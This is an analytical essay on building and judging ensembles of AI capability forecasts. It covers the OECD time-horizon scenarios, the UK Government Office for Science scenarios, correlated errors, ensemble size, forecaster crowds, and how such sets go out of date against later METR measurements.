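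The position of the fastest member also depends heavily on the 10%, which Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They report that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. Even with steady doubling, it would arrive by 2037. The dates move so much because, when *q* is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into *T*/(1 − *q*) months. At 10% that is 70 months, so the curve goes to infinity in August 2031, and at 30% it is only 23 months. At 3%, the path reaches just nine doublings by mid-2030, one more than Progress Continues. An editor could therefore place the fastest member almost anywhere by choosing a number for which there is little evidence.

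The slow end is hardly better supported. Assuming that growth stops at twice the starting level is one choice among many. METR gives two reasons for not fitting a curve that levels off: it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

The published units can also mislead because they count 24-hour days. The cap of 43,830 minutes, for example, is a month of such days. The 24 days in Progress Continues are 585 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work, but the scenario's description mentions tasks that would take a person "roughly a month". An official who plans the laboratory around one-month projects would be preparing for much shorter tasks than the extrapolation implies.

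All four paths also start from 137 minutes, so the ensemble has no spread at the beginning. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original confidence interval for GPT-5 as 68 to 281 minutes, which is about two doublings wide. Weather centres vary the starting state of their members to account for this kind of uncertainty. Using a single starting value makes little difference by 2030, when the paths are many doublings apart, but it would matter a lot for a decision about the first six months.

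The right spread also differs between kinds of task. Hobbs and colleagues applied the same rules to autonomous driving, where the doubling time was 20 months. The published figures run only from 3 hours in Progress Stalls to 1 day in both Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. A transport ministry interested in driving therefore has three distinct members instead of four, and the lowest and highest are only three doublings apart.

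### Errors that all the members share

The OECD paths diverge because they are based on different assumptions about how growth will change. They share a starting point and initial doubling time, so an error in either would shift several members at once without showing up as a difference between them.

METR has since revised both. If the OECD had started from the newer GPT-5 estimate of 214 minutes, every member would have moved up by 0.64 doublings, with the same distances between them. The members also shared a curve-fitting error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this error, corrected that March, had raised the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The note also finds that the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their listed lengths, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this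 might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

Errors of this size are small next to a spread of 14 doublings, but the doubling time matters much more. On the new suite, METR estimates 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over 56 months, steady doubling at these rates gives 8.7, 13 and 19 doublings. The last figure is higher than the OECD's accelerating path, even though it assumes no acceleration. With a first doubling of 131 days, Progress Slows would reach 6.1 doublings instead of 4.7, and Progress Accelerates would go to infinity in 2029. The choice of which years to fit therefore moves the steady path by more than the gap between it and Progress Accelerates, yet none of the four members represents a different choice.

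Statisticians describe shared error with a correlation, *r*. Suppose each member's error has a common part with variance *b*² and a part of its own with variance *w*². Then *r* = *b*²/(*b*² + *w*²), and averaging *n* members leaves an error variance of

$$b^2+\frac{w^2}{n}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

where σ² is the total for one member. The average of *m* independent members would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members used earlier for climate models, *m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.6, five members are worth about 1.5 independent ones and fifty are worth about 1.6. The extra 45 members add less than a fifth of an independent forecast, and no number of them can bring the total above 1/*r*, or 1.7. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for decision-makers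 who consult several sources, and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

A correlation of 0.6 is not unusual for people. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why are experts correlated?*, describe an exercise in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, each using the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. Other studies cited in the paper found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures can't always be used in the formula, which needs the correlation between errors, because two forecasters who are both usually right will also agree with each other. Still, AI forecasters who all start from METR's chart are unlikely to have nearly independent errors.

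In Broomell and Budescu's model of why experts agree, experts become more correlated when their sources of information are correlated and when they give those sources similar importance. They also cite work showing that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation is better than adding the one with the best individual record. For an AI ensemble, this suggests that a fifth member based on company revenues or how long firms take to adopt new tools may be more useful than a fifth way of extrapolating the same trend, even if the evidence behind it is weaker.

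*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperature and rainfall were, and recovered many of the known relationships between models with shared ancestry. The follow-up, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (2013), found that most models in the next generation were strongly tied to their predecessors. Researchers could compare sets of AI scenarios in a similar way, by listing the data, growth rates and experts each one uses.

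Shared error also makes the spread too small, because the members' disagreement reflects only *w*², the part of the error they do not share. Jewson and Hawkins correct for this in climate models by dividing the variance by 1 − *r*. An *r* of 0.6 makes the variance 2.5 times larger and the standard deviation 1.6 times larger. They applied the formula to 15 models of UK temperature with correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, because they considered it effectively impossible to estimate the real value. They wrote that it might be 0.99, which would make the standard deviation ten times larger. They admit that the method still requires an arbitrary choice, now of the correlation instead of the amount of widening.

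People can at least debate the correlation and, in principle, measure it. Jewson and Hawkins suggest tuning each climate model only on data up to 1980, then up to 1985, and so on, and comparing its forecasts for later years with what happened. AI forecasters could test mechanical rules the same way by fitting each rule to time horizons up to the end of 2023 and seeing how far it missed in 2025. These tests would be few and would overlap, but they could show whether the rules tend to miss in the same direction.

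### Whether disagreement measures uncertainty

Users often treat disagreement between experts as a measure of how uncertain the future is, mainly because it doesn't rely on experts to judge their own accuracy. If every expert gives a narrow range and the ranges don't overlap, the user can see that some of them must be overconfident without knowing which.

Weather forecasting provides good evidence for the idea. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008), in *Can multi‐model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, generated artificial forecasts whose skill and overconfidence they could control. A combination of models beat the best single model only when the single models were overconfident, because combining them widened the spread and reduced the error of the mean. In that case, adding even a poor model could improve the result. Widening a single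 model's spread did not seem to work as well, so the differences between models appear to contain information about their errors. Weigel and colleagues found the same pattern in real seasonal temperature forecasts.

The argument against is that experts can agree about a future that none of them can predict. Suppose three forecasters expect 7, 8 and 9 doublings by 2030, and each has a standard deviation of 3. If a user gives their three distributions equal weight, the total variance is

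$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{3}(9+9+9)}_{\text{within forecasters}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{3}(1+0+1)}_{\text{between forecasters}}\approx 9.7$$

The forecasters' disagreement accounts for only 7% of it. A user who had only the three central estimates would think the forecasters were almost certain. The OECD's interviews seem to fit this pattern, since the experts' expectations were closer together than the ranges they considered plausible.

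Disagreement between forecasts can also overstate uncertainty, since some of it may come from different definitions or cutoff dates. And if experts have separate sources of information and make independent errors, the average of their forecasts can be much more accurate than the spread suggests.

Changes in disagreement are an even weaker signal. For one weather ensemble, *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* concludes that variations in the spread probably had a very low correlation with variations in the actual uncertainty. *Assessing the ensemble spread error relationship* cautions that such correlations are limited even for a perfect ensemble, because they depend on how one defines skill and spread. If next year's AI forecasts are closer together than this year's, the official should hesitate to conclude that the future has become more predictable, because the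 forecasters may only have started reading each other's work.

The case against using disagreement to measure uncertainty seems stronger for AI, because forecasters share much of their data and have few past outcomes to learn from. Disagreement is best used as a rough minimum for the uncertainty, once everyone has answered the same question with the same cutoff. Asking each forecaster for a range as well as a central estimate takes little effort and captures uncertainty that disagreement leaves out.

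### Which member looks central

The choice of scale affects both the width of an ensemble and which member appears to be in the middle. Readers may well treat a middle scenario as the expected one.

The same forecasts look differently spaced depending on the chart's scale and cap. On a chart of hours with the one-month cap of 730 hours, Progress Stalls and Progress Slows lie near the bottom, at 5 and 58 hours. Progress Continues, at 585 hours, is four-fifths of the way to the cap and looks like an extreme case. On a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height, Progress Slows is halfway between the lowest member and the cap. Without the cap, the halfway point on the logarithmic chart is 8.1 doublings, and Progress Continues becomes the central case.

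Averages have the same problem. The mean of the four uncapped members is about 22,800 hours, 39 times the second-highest member, because nearly all of it comes from Progress Accelerates. Averaging the doublings and converting back to hours gives 344 hours, between Progress Slows and Progress Continues.

The spread-error relation can't show whether hours or logarithms are the right scale, because members that are exchangeable with the outcome in hours are also exchangeable with it in logarithms. The choice should depend on what the user stands to gain or lose. Suppose the new laboratory plans to pay professionals £100 an hour to time each task, as METR does with its contractors. One attempt would cost about £5,800 in Progress Slows, £58,500 in Progress Continues and £9 million in Progress Accelerates. The cost is proportional to the hours, so even a 5% chance of Progress Accelerates would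 account for most of the expected cost. No laboratory would pay £9 million to time one task, so the more useful finding is that this way of testing would become unaffordable somewhere between Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.

Doublings are more convenient when the question is about growth or delay, because at a steady rate each one takes seven months. Comparing dates is simpler if the official mainly needs to know whether the laboratory will open in time. Under the OECD's rules, the horizon reaches the one-month cap in early 2029 if progress accelerates, in August 2030 if it continues and in early 2041 if it slows. It never reaches the cap if progress stalls, so the four scenarios have no average date. The official can still see that in two of them the laboratory would face systems at that cap by the end of its first year.

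## How many members are enough

If the members of an ensemble are random draws, a ministry can quickly calculate what it misses by having four accounts of AI in 2030 instead of fifty.

### What random draws can miss

If the outcome is exchangeable with four members, it falls outside their range 40% of the time, since two of its five possible places in the ranking are at the ends. With *n* members there are *n* + 1 places, so

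$$P(\text{outside the range})=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

An event may also appear in none of the members. If it has probability *p* and the *n* members are independent draws, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Members | Outcome outside the range | No member shows a 10% event | No member shows a 5% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 73% | 86% |
| 4 | 40% | 66% | 81% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 60% |
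| 20 | 10% | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 4% | 0.5% | 8% |

The first few extra members help the most. The fifth lowers the chance that the outcome falls outside the ensemble's range by seven percentage points, and the fiftieth by less than 0.1. Still, it takes 39 members to bring that chance down to 5%, and 29 to have a 95% chance that an event with a 10% probability appears in at least one member.

Counting members also cannot give accurate estimates of small probabilities when the ensemble is small. With four members, an event with a 10% chance appears in exactly one member 29% of the time, in two or more 5% of the time, and in none 66% of the time. An official who counts members will therefore estimate the probability at zero, 25%, or at least 50%. Suppose a precaution for the laboratory is worth taking at any probability above 5%. The official should take it, but would do so only about a third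 of the time if relying on the count.

### Why the figures do not apply to chosen members

These results depend on the outcome being equally likely to take any position among the members. Nothing ensures this when editors choose the members for contrast. A deliberately wide range might contain the outcome 95% of the time, or the editors might all have overlooked the same possibility. Someone who expects the long-run trend in time horizons to hold would be confident that the outcome will be within the range of the OECD's four paths, but the faster trend since 2024 would put it above all of them.

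The number of members matters much less in a chosen set, because the range it covers depends only on its lowest and highest members. When the UK office added its Augmented Growth scenario, it put the scenario in the middle of the capability scale, where it could not widen the range. An unlikely event appears only if an editor thought of it and considered it worth including, so even a set of fifty would omit a future that nobody imagined.

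Editors who build a representative set from evenly spaced percentiles lose the guarantee, but if the forecasters are well calibrated, the outcome should fall outside the range of *n* such members with probability 1/*n*. For four members that is 25%, compared with 40% for random draws. A set chosen purely for contrast has no such figure, even if the forecasters are well calibrated.

### The centre and the tails

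Weather researchers have studied ensemble size for decades, and the number of members they recommend depends on which part of the distribution the user needs. LMU Munich's *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (2022) summarises results from a 1,000-member ensemble examined by Craig and colleagues. In theory, sampling error should eventually shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of members. The error in the mean followed this pattern with fewer than ten members. The standard deviation needed up to 100, and the 95th percentile showed no clear sign of following the pattern even with 1,000.

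The error in a ten-member mean is predictable, but the mean is not necessarily accurate. The mean of four random members typically misses the true centre by half a standard deviation. Their spread is a less reliable estimate. For a bell-shaped distribution, a standard deviation estimated from four members is typically wrong by about 40%, compared with 10% for fifty.

The European weather centre has used 50 perturbed members since 1996, and Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, asked how much it loses by not using more. He used a common score for probability forecasts, on which lower is better. If an ensemble is reliable, its expected score with *M* members is

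$$S_M=\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)S_\infty$$

where *S*∞ is the score with infinitely many members. The penalty is 2% for fifty members, 20% for five and 25% for four. Tests with up to 200 members, on forecasts from the summer of 2016, came close to this rule. For the 98th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution, though, simulated ensembles of fifty were 7% worse than infinite ones. Leutbecher, in *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, concludes that users could benefit from more than fifty, especially if they take cheap precautions against unlikely, expensive events. A ministry preparing for an AI catastrophe is in that position.

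Leutbecher also found that scientists developing a weather model can work with two to eight members. They compare two versions of the model over many forecasts, using exchangeable members and a score that corrects for ensemble size, so the errors from having few members largely average out. This finding doesn't support using small sets of AI scenarios, because an official with four accounts of 2030 has only one case and the errors can't average out.

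Another argument for small ensembles is Leith's 1974 finding that eight members were nearly optimal for reducing the error of the mean. Machete and Smith (2016), in *Demonstrating the value of larger ensembles in forecasting physical systems*, object that this result concerns only the mean, not the rest of the distribution, and they dispute the common view that about 16 members are enough. They imagined two investors who bet against each other using the same model but ensembles of different sizes, and calculated how fast the one with the larger ensemble would grow richer. They tested this on equations for gas in a star's atmosphere and on a physical electronic circuit. Doubling the ensemble still helped well beyond 16 members, and at some forecast ranges it helped even from 128 to 256.

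The gain was larger when the distribution had two humps. One test distribution had a third of its probability in one hump and two-thirds in the other. Four random draws from it would all come from the same hump 21% of the time, in which case a reader would have no hint that the other existed. The distribution for AI progress could plausibly have this shape, for instance if progress either stalls for lack of money and data or accelerates because AI systems speed up research.

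Governments can avoid the sampling problem without 1,000 AI scenarios by asking a forecaster to state the 95th percentile directly, but the answer may be badly wrong because it rests on one person's judgement. Asking more forecasters might help, and the editor could do so without giving the official more accounts to read.

### How many forecasters to ask

Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast future events, has enough data to show how accuracy changes as a crowd grows. In an essay for the platform, Bosse took questions with at least 150 early forecasters and drew random groups of five or more from them, 5,000 for each group size. He then calculated the Brier score the platform's combined forecast would have received with only those people. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if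 it doesn't.

Larger groups scored better on average, and going from 100 to 200 forecasters brought almost as large a relative improvement as going from 20 to 40. As groups grew, scores depended much less on which forecasters happened to be chosen, though this changed little beyond about 30 members. In an earlier analysis, Charles Dillon estimated a gain of 0.012 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 5 to 40 forecasters would improve the score by 0.036, a modest gain on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25.

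Bosse thinks his method slightly overstates the benefit of having more forecasters, since a small sample is more likely to miss the newest forecasts, which tend to be better. He declined to give precise figures because they changed with how he filtered the data. His figure of 30 is therefore best read as a rough guide for randomly chosen forecasters on yes-or-no questions.

A carefully selected group can be smaller. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a draft paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), analysed about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators. Averaging the whole panel's forecasts reduced error by 21% compared with a typical member's. Following the economist with the best recent record reduced it by 15%, and averaging the three with the best recent records reduced it by 25%. In 40 sets of laboratory estimates, however, matching the whole crowd took five people selected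 on their latest results, and no group selected that way beat it.

People who choose which forecasters to follow tend to pick too few. In another experiment, Mannes and colleagues let students pick any number of 11 economists to follow when forecasting an interest rate. The students most often picked two. Always following the top two from the previous round would have given an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for averaging all 11 and 0.47 for following the top three.

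A "small" group can also have thousands of members. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, studied 61,635 players of a fantasy football game, who each pick a captain every week and earn points for how well that footballer plays. Following the whole crowd's most popular choice would have earned about 280 points over a season. Following the choices of the players with the best predicted skill would have earned more than 300, for groups of any size up to 10,000. About 30 players chosen at random did as well as the whole crowd, but results for the smallest groups were noisy because single votes could sway them.

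For either/or votes, there is a case for small groups even when members are picked at random. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, uses simulations and mathematics to show that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate across a mixture of easy and hard questions. The Santa Fe Institute puts the best size at around five to seven. Suppose each person is right 80% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, and that half the questions are hard. One person is right 60% of the time overall, a majority of five 63%, and a majority of 101 only 51%, because the large group gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong. This applies to a vote on whether AI will pass some threshold by 2030, but not to how many numerical forecasts are needed to describe a range.

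Selecting the best forecasters works only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Mannes and colleagues mention an economist with the best record on a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 in late 2005 who came 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation in the next round. Forecasts of AI in 2030 have no results yet, so an editor would have to rank people on shorter-term forecasts or on reputation. Three to six forecasters are probably enough if good records exist, but it seems safer to ask about 30 if they don't.

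### Small groups of AI forecasters

An editor could also ask AI models, which are cheap enough that adding more hardly raises the cost. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an encouraging early experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions.

Very small ensembles seem to capture most of the benefit. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions, and tried to match each group's best model by combining weaker ones. They learned the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 for ensembles of three and 11 for ensembles of four or five.

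These counts make the method look better than it is, because they include any group in which even one combination worked. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched the best model, and only 6% did when Peng and colleagues weighted both models equally. An editor choosing a pair in advance could easily pick one that doesn't match the best model.

The choice of models also matters. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting firm Mantic tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 questions. The best combination used four of the models. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster earns 100, although Grok 4 was only third best on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since the two gave similar forecasts. The paper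 gives no confidence intervals, so the models' order of importance is more trustworthy than the sizes of the differences.

Adding models helps so little because they tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models, which makes them worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Pooling can even make forecasts worse when one model is much better than the rest, but relying on that model alone requires knowing beforehand which one it will be. In a tournament on business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that the top three models together, and all 20 together, did worse than the best one alone.

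All these experiments measured the accuracy of a combined forecast, mostly on questions that were answered within months. They don't show whether the time horizon in 2030 would fall between the lowest and highest of four AI forecasts. An editor could reasonably add three or four dissimilar models to a panel of people, but should not count each one as another independent opinion.

### The practical limit

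The main argument for three to five members is that readers have limited time. Suppose each member is described in 3,000 words and an official reads 240 words a minute. Four accounts take 50 minutes to read, which fits into the preparation for a meeting. Thirteen, the number of combinations that passed the UK office's consistency checks in 2023, would take nearly three hours. If a workshop needs 90 minutes to work out how a plan would fare in one future, it can cover four futures in a day, but 13 would take more than three days.

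Memory also limits the number of useful accounts, because a reader has to remember how each differs from the others. Four accounts make six pairs to compare, five make ten, and 13 make 78. Officials who confuse two accounts in a discussion, or remember only the most dramatic one, gain little from the rest.

These sums make the limit plausible but do not establish it. The UK office and the Centre for Future Generations each cut a longer list to five, which shows that experienced editors consider five manageable, but not that readers use five accounts better than three or eight. None of the forecaster studies described above varied the number of futures a decision-maker had to read.

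The limit also applies only to written accounts. A table of percentiles takes a minute to read, and a workshop can split into groups that each discuss different futures. An editor could therefore ask 30 people for their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, publish the combined figures in a table, and write four accounts to explain what the figures might mean. The official would get information about the tails without reading 30 accounts.

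Within the limit, the right number of members depends on the decision. An account is worth including if it could change what the official does. If accounts of slow progress and stalled progress would both lead the official to choose the same small laboratory, one of them is enough for that decision.

### Odd numbers and the middle member

Some planners prefer four scenarios to three or five because they think users given an odd number tend to adopt the middle one. This is plausible, since an official who knows little about AI but must put a single figure in a budget may well see the middle scenario as the safest choice.

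The evidence for it is weak, and the studies of forecasters above do not test it. In the closest one, Goldstein and colleagues found in a simple model that crowds with an even number of members did worse than similar crowds with an odd number. This happened only because even numbers allow tied votes, which have no bearing on how people read scenarios.

A set of five has an obvious middle only if its members line up on a single scale. In the UK set, Open Frontier is the middle scenario for job displacement but ties for the lowest capability score. Readers may still be tempted to pick a midpoint or a default when the number of scenarios is even. A reader of the OECD's four scenarios could settle halfway between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, which is about 185 hours when measured in doublings, or treat Progress Continues as the default because of its name.

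Adopting the middle member can be reasonable. If five members are random draws or evenly spaced percentiles, the middle one is a sensible single estimate, though it would be a mistake to plan only for that one. In a set chosen for contrast, the middle member may be there only to complete the range, and a reader who takes it as the forecast is misled. Stating the members' weights would correct that impression, whereas dropping a fifth member just to reach an even number could remove a future that the plan needs to handle.

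## What happens when the ensemble is not updated

A ministry will use an ensemble months or years after its editor stopped looking at evidence, however well the editor chose the forecasts. METR's measurements since October 2025 and the UK's decision to rewrite its scenarios show how quickly such a set can become outdated.

### Delay before publication and ageing afterwards

An ensemble starts to go out of date at its information cutoff. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and the OECD published their paper on 3 February 2026, so their ensemble was about four months old when it appeared.

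The first UK set was published after a much longer delay. The Government Office for Science wrote it for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, using evidence from October 2023, and dated it January 2024. It is an annex to a discussion paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the update log of DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023) shows that the scenarios went online on 28 April 2025. The second edition replaced them on 15 June 2026. The first set was therefore unpublished for about 18 months and was the current public edition for less than 14 months.

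If the time horizon doubles every *T* months, a delay of *d* months puts the ensemble's starting point too low by a factor of

$$2^{d/T}$$

If the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 1.5 over the OECD's four months and by a factor of 6 over the UK's 18 months. If it doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates for models since 2023, the factors are about 1.9 and 18.

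Delay and ageing add up for the reader but need different remedies. An editor can reduce the delay by reviewing faster, or by updating the starting figures in the last week before publication. The second UK edition came close to this, since it lists a source consulted on 20 May 2026, less than four weeks before publication. Nothing done before publication prevents ageing afterwards. An official who opens the OECD paper in January 2027 will see a document less than a year old, but its evidence will be 15 months old.

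### The OECD paths against METR's later measurements

The four OECD paths share a starting point and a first doubling time, so if each grows steadily within a doubling, they are identical from October 2025 until May 2026. Measurements from those months can show whether the shared starting pace was right, but not which path is most accurate.

METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose when METR changed its test suite in January 2026. A fair comparison therefore has to start the paths from the estimate made on the same suite as the later measurement, as in this table.

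| Model and date of METR's estimate | Time horizon in hours (interval) | All four OECD paths at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025, old suite | 4.8 (1.8 to 21) | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, re-estimated on new suite | 5.3 (2.8 to 12) | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, new suite | 12 (5 to 66) | 5.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026, new suite | no reliable figure, probably above 16 | 7.1 |

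The lowest scenario in the ensemble, Progress Stalls, may have been exceeded before the OECD published it. Its ceiling for 2030 is twice GPT-5's horizon, or 4.6 hours on the old suite. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker on 19 December 2025 with an estimate of 4.8 hours. On the new suite, however, the ceiling is 7.1 hours and the estimate for Opus 4.5 is 5.3 hours. The intervals are too wide to show on either suite whether Opus 4.5 exceeded the ceiling.

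Claude Opus 4.6 provides stronger evidence. Its estimate of 12 hours is more than twice what any of the paths gives for February 2026, and even the Progress Accelerates path doesn't reach 12 hours until about October. Starting the paths in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, would raise them only to 6.5 hours. But the lower end of the estimate's interval, 5 hours, is just below the paths, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR as insisting that "extremely noisy" is meant literally. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for an upper limit on its ability.

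By May the suite could no longer give a usable reading. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The timing suggests that the new model's horizon was above 16 hours. If so, it was more than double the level of the paths, but nobody can say by how much. METR's list is also incomplete. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon when METR last updated the tracker's list of missing models.

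METR's central estimates therefore rose above the ensemble's entire range for these dates. Each measurement alone is too uncertain to prove this, and because the measurements share tasks, they are not independent confirmations. Still, all of them are above the ensemble's paths, and growth between models tested on the same tasks is more reliable than the level measured for any one model.

The range for 2030 has held up better because the members are far apart by then. The data have probably passed the 2030 level of only one member, Progress Stalls. Progress Slows reaches about 90 hours by mid-2030 if it starts from the newer GPT-5 estimate. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach about 2,000 hours by mid-2030, between Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The 2030 outcome could therefore still fall within the ensemble's range, even though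 the first year's did not.

A different measure also suggests that the pace changed soon after the OECD's cutoff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a METR study of Anthropic from November 2026. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In Progress Accelerates, the doubling time doesn't halve until late 2028. However, the METR study covers one company and includes unreleased models. According to thezvi, one could argue that public models alone show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

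The result also depends on the task. If Naam is right that horizons on real research work have grown much more slowly, the data might still fall within the range of an ensemble about that kind of work. The OECD's software paths describe well-specified software tasks, and for those an official should treat Progress Stalls as overtaken and the other three paths as starting too low.

### The UK's slowest trajectory against the proofs of autumn 2026

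Most of the UK set is written in words, with no charted line to compare with measurements, so the best one can do is check each sentence separately.

In the Government Office for Science's slowest trajectory, which the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios share, AI systems in 2030 outperform experts in fields where a computer can check the answer but "remain limited at producing novel insights". At the lowest capability score, they support scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on their own. This trajectory's examples of fields where AI outperforms experts do not include mathematics, which appears only in the middle trajectory.

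Within five months of publication, AI systems had gone past that limit in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P versus NP and open since the late 1970s. The same month, The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that a start-up's research system had proved another long-open conjecture on the third day of a run.

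Finding a proof for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades takes ideas they didn't have. Those ideas seem to count as "novel insights" if anything in mathematics does, even though the finished proof is the sort of checkable result at which AI is expected to excel under the trajectory.

The other limits in the trajectory have held up better. In it, people also remain better than AI at open-ended tasks, strategic thinking and judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR's November update found models below human level at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new line of research.

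The slowest trajectory is therefore wrong about mathematics but still plausible about much office work. A department could correct it by rewriting one or two sentences, which is easier than correcting a numerical path that starts in the wrong place. But Slow Burn and Open Frontier, in which progress slows only after 2028, both need the same correction. The department would now have to explain how mathematical ability in 2030 could be lower than it was in 2026, or drop the limit that implies this.

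Task length was also close to its limit when the second edition came out. In the trajectory, AI in 2030 completes checkable tasks that would take an experienced person "days". The office's introduction reports a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is already a day and a half of work.

### What the second UK edition changed

The office rewrote the scenarios, renamed them all, and changed most of the capability scores. Its annex matches each new scenario with the most similar old one.

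| First edition | Capability | Second edition | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Augmented Growth (new themes) | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 |

The average capability score fell from 3.6 to 2.6. A reader who compared only the scores would conclude that the office had become more sceptical about AI progress between 2023 and 2026, a period when AI improved faster than many people expected.

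AI Disappoints and Slow Burn have the same score, although the systems in Slow Burn are far more capable, because the scale changed between editions. In the first edition, the lowest score meant gradual improvement, with systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks by themselves, so that was no longer a possible future for the leading systems. In the second edition, a score of 1 means systems that automate many digital tasks but struggle with longer, open-ended ones.

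The evidence justified raising the bottom of the scale, since a scenario about chatbots that only answer questions would have wasted a department's time. The office also explains that scores are relative to the present. But a department that had written "prepare for capability 3" into a plan in 2025 would now be preparing for something different, even though the plan's wording was the same. When statisticians change the base year of a price index, they handle a similar problem by publishing both versions for an overlapping period. The office could have done the same by scoring the five old scenarios on the new scale.

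The annex is also an unreliable record of the changes. It explains why Open Frontier's capability score fell but does not mention that Transformation Economy's fell from 4 to 3. It gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2, but the scenario itself has 3. These are small errors, but a reader who wants to know what the office changed its mind about would have to compare the two editions line by line.

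### Giving old members new weights

A user who can't rewrite the members can still change how much weight each one gets. Bayes' rule gives a consistent way to do it. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of member *i* before a new measurement, and *Lᵢ* the likelihood, which is how probable that measurement would be if the member were right. The new weight is

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}$$

If measurement errors follow a bell-shaped curve on the scale of doublings, with standard deviation *σ*, then

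$$L_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *y* is the measured number of doublings since the start and *xᵢ* is the number that member *i* gives for that date.

Reweighting the OECD paths achieves little in the first year. After 12 months, Progress Stalls is at 1.0 doublings, Progress Slows at 1.55, Progress Continues at 1.71 and Progress Accelerates at 1.79. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite is about two doublings wide, which suggests a *σ* of roughly 0.5. If each path starts with a weight of 25% and METR measures exactly 1.71, the value for Progress Continues, the new weights are 11%, 29%, 30% and 30%, so a stall becomes less likely but the other three paths remain almost equally likely.

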